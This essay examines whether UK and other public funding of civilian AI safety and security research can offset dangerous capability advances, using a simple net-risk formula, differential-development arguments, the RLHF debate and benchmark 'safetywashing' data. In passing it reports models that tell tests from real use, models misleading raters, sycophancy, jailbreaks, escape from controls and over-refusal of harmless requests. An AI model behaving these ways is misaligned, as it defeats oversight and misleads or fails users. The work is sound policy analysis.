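# Can public funding of civilian AI research offset dangerous capability advances?

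## What it would mean for public research to offset a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm through misuse or loss of control, such as skill at breaking into the computers that run a power grid. A government can respond by funding civilian AI research, which is AI research directed toward non-military purposes, including safety testing, protective tools and benign science. It hopes that the results will make up for the added danger. Whether they can depends on how much danger the capability adds, how much harm the research prevents, and how much danger the research itself creates.

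The British government announced a large programme of this kind on 24 October 2026, four days before the autumn Budget. HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), listed four security items, which come to £415m:

- £165m for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100m pays for a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65m for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.
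- £120m for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. The 2025 Spending Review had already given it £240m, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.
- £70m for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
- £60m for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to improve cyber defences. It includes a £25m challenge fund for British companies.

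The Treasury announced industrial and economic spending at the same time. EconoTimes, in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), added this up to £206m, including £60m for a Sovereign AI Fund that invests in British AI companies, £60m for research and procurement, and £18m for a chip-design academy. With the £415m for security programs, the total is £621m, a figure the government did not present. DSIT, the science and technology ministry, had set up a Sovereign AI Unit a year earlier with up to £500m. In the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £40m for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls, and £24m for cyber security in public services (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026).

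Not all of this is strictly civilian research. The vulnerability centre will mostly run tools rather than do research, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, takes part in the biosecurity initiative. The industrial funding may also add to the danger that the security funding addresses, because it helps a country build more AI.

The Treasury described the purpose as strengthening Britain's ability to manage the risks, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it as "staying ahead of emerging threats". Staying ahead is a bigger promise, because a country can manage its risks better and still become less safe each year, only more slowly than it otherwise would. The difference concerns net risk, the expected harm after counting both the added threat and the added protection. Research lowers risk if net risk is smaller with the research than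 without it, but offsetting a capability advance means keeping net risk from rising above its level before the advance.

### Displacement, protection and steering

Displacement is the hope that benign work will draw people, money or computing power away from dangerous work. The AI Biosecurity Lab illustrates how hard this would be to establish. OpenAI will give the lab £100m in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100m in model credits, access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). None of this is cash, as The Next Web's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out. Credits to use the companies' models and machines displace dangerous work only if the same machines would otherwise have been used for it, which would not be the case if the developer had spare capacity. The lab also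 plans to hire from industry, but this slows the development of stronger models only if the recruits leave teams doing that work rather than safety teams. The lab's scale also makes displacement less likely, since AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Protection reduces the harm a capability causes without removing the capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which developers build a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, and an initial harm is followed by a wider impact. The paper calls measures that change what developers build, or who gets access to it, "capability-modifying". Adaptation measures act further down the chain and take the capability and its spread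 as given. The paper compares this distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and give the example of a criminal who uses a language model to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. Avoidance could include keeping employees' contact details private, which makes the attack harder to attempt. Defence could include training employees to recognise such emails and limiting how many of them can open sensitive files. Remedy could include planting false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen material does less damage once the criminal sells it.

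Most of the British security money falls under adaptation. The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre count as defence, and new vaccines would mostly count as remedy. The AI Security Institute is harder to place because its tests don't prevent harm by themselves. They help if the results lead a developer to change or withhold a model, or show defenders what to prepare for.

How much protection a given sum buys depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to cause harm compared with preventing it, with given resources. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives an unfavourable example. Even if public institutions have far more computing power than an attacker, it may be much easier to use AI to design and release a bioweapon than to produce a vaccine and get it to a population. The balance may be better in cyber security, where a defender can repair a flaw before anyone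 exploits it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly includes tools that favour defenders and faster patching among the priorities for cyber research.

Public funders can steer private research by offering grants, prizes or promises to buy, which can draw firms toward protective work they would otherwise neglect. The Cyber Shield's challenge fund is an attempt at this. Economists have mostly studied how public research money affects the amount that firms spend. Crowding in occurs when public research spending leads firms to spend more on research, and crowding out occurs when it leads them to spend less or takes researchers and equipment from them. Economists often express the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. If the elasticity of private to public spending were 0.2,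 a ten per cent rise in public spending would raise private spending by about two per cent.

Net risk depends as much on the kind of private research as on the amount. Public money that attracts more private AI research of every kind may speed up dangerous capabilities along with the defences against them. Crowding out private research, which economists usually count as a failure, would reduce danger if the work firms dropped was dangerous.

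### The arithmetic of an offset

A simple formula keeps the two claims apart:

Loss = T(1 − p)

T is the threat, the harm we would expect without any prevention. Protection prevents a share p of that harm, so the share that gets through is 1 − p, and the loss is the net risk. Displacement acts on T, protection acts on p, and steering can act on either. A capability test score does not measure T. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because the harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable real systems are.

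Suppose that T starts at 100 and p at 0.5, so that the loss is 50. The units are arbitrary and the numbers illustrative. A capability advance then raises T to 130. With protection unchanged, the loss rises to 65. To bring it back to 50, the share that gets through must fall to 50/130, or about 0.385, so p must reach about 0.615. In general, if the threat grows from T₀ to T₁ and protection starts at p₀, an offset requires

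p₁ ≥ 1 − (T₀/T₁)(1 − p₀)

The research may itself raise the threat through spillovers, which are knowledge, skill or tools from one project that benefit others who did not pay for it. Spillovers, usually an argument for public research, can do harm here because much protective AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. A program that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help an intruder as well as the hospital. If the programme's spillovers raise T by a further 5 per cent, from 130 to 136.5, p must reach about 0.634 for an offset.

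| Case | T | p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capability advance | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| After the advance, no programme | 130 | 0.50 | 65 |
| Offset, programme without spillovers | 130 | 0.615 | 50 |
| Offset, programme with spillovers | 136.5 | 0.634 | 50 |
| Useful programme that falls short of an offset | 136.5 | 0.58 | 57.3 |
| Weak programme with the same spillovers | 136.5 | 0.52 | 65.5 |

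A programme that achieves p = 0.58 leaves a loss of about 57. That is less than the 65 it would have been without the programme but more than the 50 it was before the advance, so the money reduced risk even though the danger grew overall.

The weak programme in the last row raises protection from 0.50 to 0.52 but still leaves the public slightly worse off than no programme would. With spillovers of 5 per cent, p has to exceed about 0.524 before the programme leaves the public better off. This gives a more exact meaning to differential technology development, the policy of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. A programme can speed up both kinds and still lower risk if the share of harm that gets through falls by enough to outweigh the rise in T.

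Displacement would make an offset easier. If benign work drew enough effort away from dangerous work to hold T at 120 instead of 130, without spillovers, the p needed for an offset would drop from 0.615 to 0.583. The same protection of 0.58 would then leave a loss of 50.4, almost a full offset. A modest effect on the threat, if it exists, can therefore matter a good deal.

Avoidance, defence and remedy can also combine to reduce harm. If each stops about 21 per cent of the harm that reaches it, half of the original harm gets through, as in the starting case. Raising each to about 27 per cent would offset the rise in T from 100 to 130. This assumes the measures do not fail together, which is optimistic where one attack can disable several defences.

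The formula describes a single moment, but the two quantities can change at different times. A developer can release a model in a day, while a vaccine programme or a repair of old government software takes years. If T rises now and protection takes two years to offset it, the public bears the higher loss in the meantime. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Treasury gave no date for deploying the cyber tools.

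### What a measurement would require

To place a real programme in the table, an evaluator needs an outcome to measure, a comparison with what would have happened without the programme, and a count of its side effects.

The outcome measured has to be harm, or something with a known relation to harm, but governments more readily report outputs. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. This work is useful, but the number can't be converted into a value of p. Attackers might never have targeted some of those flaws, and one flaw that the pilots missed might be enough for a serious breach. An evaluator would want to know how often intrusions succeeded afterwards and how much damage they did.

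The effect of defensive research is even harder to judge for rare catastrophes. Ten years without an engineered pandemic would be consistent with either a strong defence or a threat that was never large, so the evaluator has to estimate expected harm from models and exercises. Estimates of T are also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting for proof.

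To judge whether the danger has been offset, an evaluator compares the loss now with the loss before the capability advance. To show that the programme lowered risk, the evaluator needs to know the loss that would have occurred at the same date without it, which nobody can observe directly. In the example, harm rises from 50 to 57, so a before-and-after comparison makes a useful programme look like a failure. Harm may also fall because companies improved their own security or criminals turned to other targets, so even a full offset would not prove that the public money had caused it.

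An economic model of research funding, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), illustrates how a badly matched comparison can make a programme look more effective than it is. It assumes that customers get all the computing power they can use once frontier development is finished, with or without the funded research. If customers were served less well after development finished than while it was slowed, gains with another cause would appear in the model as benefits of safety research.

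The same model includes one kind of side effect, the services that customers lose when research delays completion. For the British package, the side effects would also include tools that leak to attackers, private protective work that the public money replaces, and safety researchers whom the new bodies hire away from companies. Any dangerous capabilities that the industrial spending helps to create would count too, even though that spending comes from a different budget line. The Next Web reported that the government had given no start date for the biosecurity lab and no period over which it would spend the £100m. Without those dates, an evaluator cannot determine the year in which harm should begin to change.

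## The case that public money can put protection ahead of danger

Advocates of funding protective research start from the view that governments can rarely stop a profitable technology but can often influence when it arrives. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that no ban can be fully enforced while the world has many independent powers, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a few violations do limited damage, but not for tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the natural environment, because a single violation might be fatal. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

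In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to speed up research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible, so that defences would be in place before many groups could attack. Research money can bring a vaccine forward, but delaying a weapon takes secrecy, export controls or law. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) thinks that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He points out that house locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar.

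### Making the order of technologies a matter of policy

Twenty years later, in *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. They treat the relative timing of technologies as something policy can change, and ask funders to look at a whole portfolio instead of judging each technology alone. For example, a government that pays for better DNA-making machines could also pay for software that screens orders for dangerous sequences, and try to have the software ready first. They published a later version in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

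They distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. One of the group, Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of each:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are coded locks against unauthorised use.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it does, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
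- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power can replace coal, for instance.

In the formula for net risk, safety technologies and substitutes mostly lower the threat, T, while defensive technologies raise p, the share of harm prevented. Substitutes best fit the hope that safer technology will displace dangerous technology, but they lower T only if people give up the riskier version, and few would do that for a safer AI system that is much worse at its job.

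Sandberg uses vaccines to illustrate why the order of inventions matters. He sees no strong reason why they had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, he argues, the peoples of the Americas could have escaped the epidemics that followed European contact. Both technologies would still have arrived, but with far fewer deaths. An earlier version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, so a government that has missed the ideal moment may still have reason to spend.

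Sandberg also gives two political reasons for preferring new funding to restrictions. The first is that researchers resist cuts to their field but readily follow new money. The second is that a protective project needs only one willing funder, so a useful vaccine project can go ahead even if nine out of ten agencies wrongly reject it. Holding back a dangerous technology, by contrast, requires everyone capable of building it to abstain, and a single laboratory could release a dangerous organism that nine others had rightly refused to release.

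### Defensive acceleration and its British version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularised a similar idea among technologists under the name d/acc. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin wants technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that where attack is easy, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then rules permanently.

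He describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 to show how this might work. Scientists sequence the virus, and owners of pocket air testers can soon download an update that lets the devices detect it. Filters and ventilation have already reduced transmission indoors. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus and stay at home if they are infected. Together these measures bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak dies out. No single measure has to be very effective, and most of the equipment is in use before anyone knows which virus is coming.

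Buterin's distrust of central authority fits awkwardly with a government research programme. He points out that several governments funded experiments to make viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the Covid pandemic. He also accepts that defence may not be enough if very powerful AI is only a few years away. In that case, he would make people legally liable for the harm AI does and, if that seemed too weak, build the means to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

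In Britain, defensive acceleration has entered discussions of national security and industrial policy. Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first AI Safety Summit, called it "one of the most important ideas in the world today", according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin on its podcast. Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator Clifford co-founded, set up a programme for companies inspired by Buterin's essay. Clifford defines the idea very broadly, as "building the infrastructure for the future where our values win".

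In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (2025), Richard Moulange quotes that definition and finds that it gives governments and funders little guidance. He proposes three steps.

Governments should first choose the domains that matter most to their strategy. Moulange chooses chemical and biological defence, which Britain's Strategic Defence Review had called urgent and essential.

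Within those domains, they should develop defence-favouring technologies earlier, faster or further than others. To choose these technologies, he borrows questions from Jason Matheny, who headed the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Matheny asks how long a rival state would need to turn a technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long a terrorist group with the resources of the early al-Qaeda would need.

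Finally, governments should make sure defenders use the result. Moulange thinks researchers neglect this step most. They often announce that a new AI tool for biology will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it. The tool may be no better than what they already have, or so badly documented that it takes a month to install. He recommends that funders confirm demand before they pay, give defenders early prototypes, and run randomised trials to measure how much a tool helps them. He also wants defenders to get early access to the strongest AI models.

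Those trials would supply some of the evidence needed to estimate p. Moulange says much less about how to turn a prototype into something hospitals or laboratories can use at scale. He acknowledges that this is especially difficult in Britain, where many start-ups fail before they grow.

These authors also differ in how much they promise. Sandberg says that changing the order in which technologies arrive may reduce overall risk but is not a cure-all. Moulange says defensive acceleration aims to "negate the serious and growing risks" from AI, which amounts to offsetting them. Most of the arguments for the policy support Sandberg's weaker claim.

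### Why markets undersupply protection

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they pay, and if one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Suppose a thousand companies use the same free software, and a £1m repair to it would save each of them £10,000. The repair would save the companies £10m in total, but none has a reason to pay for it alone, because each would save only £10,000. A government that paid for the repair would produce a benefit worth ten times the cost, without having to outspend the software industry.

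The problem also exists between countries. Bostrom called reducing risks to all humanity a global public good and wanted countries to share the cost fairly. Without such an arrangement, each government has a reason to leave the spending to others. Nielsen also counts safety and security among the goods that markets often undersupply, though he notes that Buterin leaves open how to change the market.

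Caleb Watney's testimony to the US Congress, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023), applied the argument to AI research. He argued that public money could still change the direction of research, even though private companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. He said models had become much more capable without equal progress in security, reliability or interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. A company earns more from a new product than from a general understanding of how models work. It also has an incentive to publicise the tests on which its own models do well, which leaves buyers and governments without a common standard. Watney proposed public funding for interpretability, defensive cyber security, better tests of AI models, and methods that protect personal data during training.

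The Institute for Progress, the think tank that Watney co-founded, estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment accounted for about 2 per cent of published AI papers and roughly $100m a year in spending. (Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The estimate appears in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals from around the summer of 2025. Spending has probably grown since then, as Britain's new money for its AI Security Institute suggests. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put the number of people working on AI verification, one part of this protective research, at barely 50 worldwide in 2026. Verification would allow countries that distrust each other to check each other's use of AI chips.

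If the $100m estimate is roughly right, another $100m a year would double funding for safety research but add only 0.1% to private spending of $100bn. The extra money may also be unusually productive because, as Sandberg observes, the first studies in a new area often yield large gains, while later ones need more work for each advance. But doubling the money does not double the protection, and a sum can be too small to have any effect. Watney judged OpenAI's $1m grant programme for cyber defence, launched in 2023, "orders of magnitude too small to effectively shape research".

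The argument is weaker for protection that someone will pay for anyway. Banks buy security for their own networks, and the Institute for Progress accepts that AI developers have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models. Public money can add most where the beneficiaries are numerous, poor or hard to charge. Moulange gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine and then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

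### What advocates would fund

The Institute for Progress wants the American government to pay for useful science and security projects that companies are unlikely to undertake. It argues that early choices in AI have lasting effects, because much depends on whether people develop the offensive or the defensive use of a capability first. Its precedents include the Human Genome Project, which put genetic data in the public domain before companies could patent it, and Operation Warp Speed, which helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months.

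The programme has become more specific since then. Fist and colleagues, who also work with the institute, recommend $80m a year for a system to detect new pathogens in travellers, waste water and hospitals. They also want the government to commit to buying antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and to fund large trials of ways to clean indoor air. For cyber security, they propose spending three years finding and fixing flaws in widely used free software, and using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. They also recommend at least $84m a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's body for testing AI.

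Fist and colleagues see these projects partly as an alternative to restrictions. They argue that if important software had been more secure at the start of 2026, the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable might not have led the American government to limit its use. Chinese models and models that anyone can download have trailed the best American ones by around eight months. Fist and colleagues therefore expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, about four months after they wrote. Detecting pathogens and rewriting old software will take much longer, so most of the programme could only help against later models.

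The Institute for Progress thinks faster defence "may be sufficient" in cyber security, since defenders can use the same AI skills as attackers and deploy them quickly. But in parts of biology, it expects vaccines and air-cleaning equipment to spread too slowly to counter the worst pandemics, so it also wants controls on who can order DNA. Its case that investment can offset dangerous advances therefore applies mainly to cyber security.

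Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* extends the argument to proposals for a joint AI project between countries. Many such proposals would give the project a monopoly on all of the most advanced AI development, which would block helpful systems along with dangerous ones. Forethought would limit the monopoly to training that both uses more than a set amount of computing power and aims at especially dangerous abilities. It worries most about automated AI research, because this could make all the other abilities improve very quickly.

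Outside that limit, governments would encourage AI systems that help people manage the risks. Forethought lists systems for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and rapid teaching. Governments could build these systems themselves or support them with grants, prizes or advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product that meets a set standard. If AI progress becomes very fast, officials will have less time to understand each change, and such systems could help them keep up. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race if they could use many advanced systems. A system that finds treaties from which both sides gain would be useful even if a rival had it.

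This kind of protection works through better decisions, so its effect on harm would be harder to measure than a vaccine's. Forethought also admits that outsiders might adapt a permitted model to do something prohibited. It would accept a slightly greater risk from dangerous capabilities if the helpful ones bring large enough benefits.

### What has to be true

Public money can lower risk in the way these authors hope only if funders know in advance which technologies favour defence. Those technologies must also arrive in time to prevent much of the harm, and defenders must adopt them. The research must reveal little that helps attackers.

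Adoption can fail even when a government controls both the technology and its users. According to Sandberg, the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, was slow to install them, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

A funder must first be able to identify protective technologies in advance, because funding the wrong technology can do harm if the research succeeds. Quantum-safe encryption is a clear example of such a technology. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break nearly all the encryption in use today. Sandberg presents the new encryption methods that would resist such a machine as a good example of differential technology development. Researchers know the threat before it exists, and the new methods counter it directly. People disagree about encryption in general because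 it protects criminals as well as hospitals, but criminals already have it, so replacing the old methods mainly preserves the protection everyone has now.

Protein design is much more ambiguous. Scientists use AI to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, and these proteins can block a disease or make one worse. Moulange considers the technology neutral in itself but dangerous in a field where attackers already have the advantage. Fist and colleagues explain that AI tools may widen that advantage because attackers mostly lack knowledge, which the tools provide, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment.

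In the earlier example, the capability advance left a loss of 65. If better protein design then raises T by 10 per cent, from 130 to 143, protection has to rise from 0.50 to about 0.545 to keep the loss at 65. Better vaccine designs might achieve that if design were the main cause of delay, but they would achieve much less if most of the delay came from trials and manufacturing. A funder would therefore have to look beyond the technology and find out who will use the tool, how soon, and what else is holding each side back.

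Bostrom's original paper listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies that countries should develop early, because it could help control the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, and he wonders whether the classification depends on which danger gets the most attention at the time. Experts have also disagreed about whether missile defence is protective. A shield protects cities, but many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed system would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation.

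Experts can also miss a danger. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who in the 1960s studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors let him publish because they saw no military value in the work, and American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of a technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose uses are hard to predict. This is a serious difficulty for AI, and a reason to prefer narrow projects, such as repairs to a particular piece of software, over broad grants to make AI more useful to science. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds regularly reassess each line of work. A government could then stop funding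 research that turned out to favour attackers, although it could not withdraw published results.

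## The case that public research adds to the danger

The case against public funding is that research with a good purpose will often raise the threat, T, and that the protection it provides will come too late to make up for the increase. A method that makes AI models better at medicine also makes them better at other things. Anyone can use a published result the same day, while hospitals and power companies may take years to install a new defence.

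A programme that raises T by a share s must raise protection by at least (1 − p₀) × s/(1 + s) to leave the public no worse off, where p₀ is the share of harm prevented at the start. If s is 5 per cent, protection must rise by about 2.4 percentage points when p₀ is 0.5 and by about 4.3 points when p₀ is 0.1. Spillovers therefore do the most harm where defences are weak, which may be where a government most wants to spend.

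### How benign research can help attackers

Most leading AI systems are general-purpose models, so a technique that improves their reasoning or planning also makes them better at harmful tasks. Narrow tools can have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues describe a program for making molecules less toxic, which researchers modified with trivial effort to make them more toxic. Research on predicting dangerous capabilities may also help to create them. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities for AI security, one respondent worried that work on forecasting new capabilities would lead to dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits.

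Alignment research tries to make AI systems follow the intentions of the people in charge of them, but a model that does this well can be useful to a terrorist or a censor. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censorship, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques may make catastrophic misuse more likely.

Neither paper calls for an end to the research. *Position* points out that criminals could use AI much more easily without safeguards, and that misalignment becomes more dangerous as systems act with less supervision. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends searching for methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a model's behaviour. It also recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of dual-use risks, which a public funder could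 make a condition of a grant.

Students also learn to train large models on public grants, and may later join companies that develop the most advanced AI. Civilian nuclear aid raised a similar concern, because people who learn to run reactors may later work on weapons. The Genesis Mission, a large American programme for AI in science, aims to train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of them will probably learn to use AI in fields such as fusion or materials, and few will learn to build the most advanced models. Safety researchers are a harder case because they need many of the same skills as people who make models more capable, but companies also need them to make their products safer.

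Public data, software and computing power can help attackers who have no contact with the researchers. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Another study they cite found that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source.

Funders can respond by restricting access. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its protein-design system, and some developers leave data about pathogens out of training. Restrictions also reduce the benefits, because scientists outside the selected group cannot use the tool. Developers have to apply them before publishing a model, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

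### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known commercial spillover from safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer shows people two answers from a model and asks which they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

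1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, about 73 per cent of people should prefer A. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions and train the model to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, for example if a model learned to mislead its raters, but he wanted a working method that researchers could improve. His team finished its first project with language models in 2019, and other OpenAI staff later used the method in products. OpenAI was not a public funder, so this is evidence about safety research in general rather than about government money.

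OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, and critics replied in the comments. One of them, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. He believed ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect similar to $10bn of extra investment in AI.

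Christiano replied that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could easily try it, and because few people had noticed how much models had improved since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. He thought that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that avoiding it would have made people underestimate what AI could do, so that progress came later but more abruptly. He also expected most useful safety research to happen when systems were close to being dangerous and researchers could study real failures.

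The evidence available in 2023 did not settle the argument. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, had become notorious for its hostile replies. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest.

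Christiano conceded that his team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else, because more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, required models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He thought a better argument that safety researchers had done harm was that some of them had helped to train the large language models themselves.

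Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that improvements in AI increasingly came from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as RLHF. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with automatic checks of answers in mathematics and programming, which requires no human ratings. This supports Christiano's view that companies had strong reasons of their own to develop such methods. It also supports Habryka's view that the methods were commercially valuable and that safety researchers had helped develop one of them early.

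### Safety scores that rise with capability

A funder could try to avoid such spillovers by paying only for work that improves safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can identify that work. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

The researchers took 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability and put them on a common scale. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results.

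Next, Ren and colleagues compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer result. The correlation is 100 per cent if the two rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other, and the researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

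| What the model has to do | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognise what people consider morally acceptable | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoid common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Give answers that people would like | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
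| Express the right amount of confidence | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resist prompts written to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. More capable models scored worse on some of the others. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they had more knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The results also depended on the measure used. The Brier score, a different measure of confidence, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with general capability because it also rewards accuracy.

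These correlations show that a developer could improve many safety scores just by building a larger model, though not that safety research makes models more capable. A government that paid for better results on TruthfulQA might therefore be paying for an improvement that would have happened anyway, or for a more capable model described as a safer one. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. They also warn that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

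Later studies suggest that safety benchmarks measure several different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. One score from BBQ, a bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, although it is often the only bias result that companies report. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models. One was strictness in refusing requests, and the strictest models tended to refuse harmless requests too.

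*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 under one scoring rule and 0.16 under another. On the benchmark's main score, a model that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

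*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) would nevertheless turn Ren and colleagues' method into a spending rule. A fund would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability was below a set threshold. The rule could exclude some obvious cases, but a new project may have results from only a few models, and small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. The rule might also have approved RLHF in 2017, when researchers were testing it on video games and simulated robots, before anyone sold chatbots trained with it.

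Poor measurement may become a bigger problem as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that automation could speed up both capability and safety work, but that safety may gain less because it is harder to measure.

### The Genesis Mission

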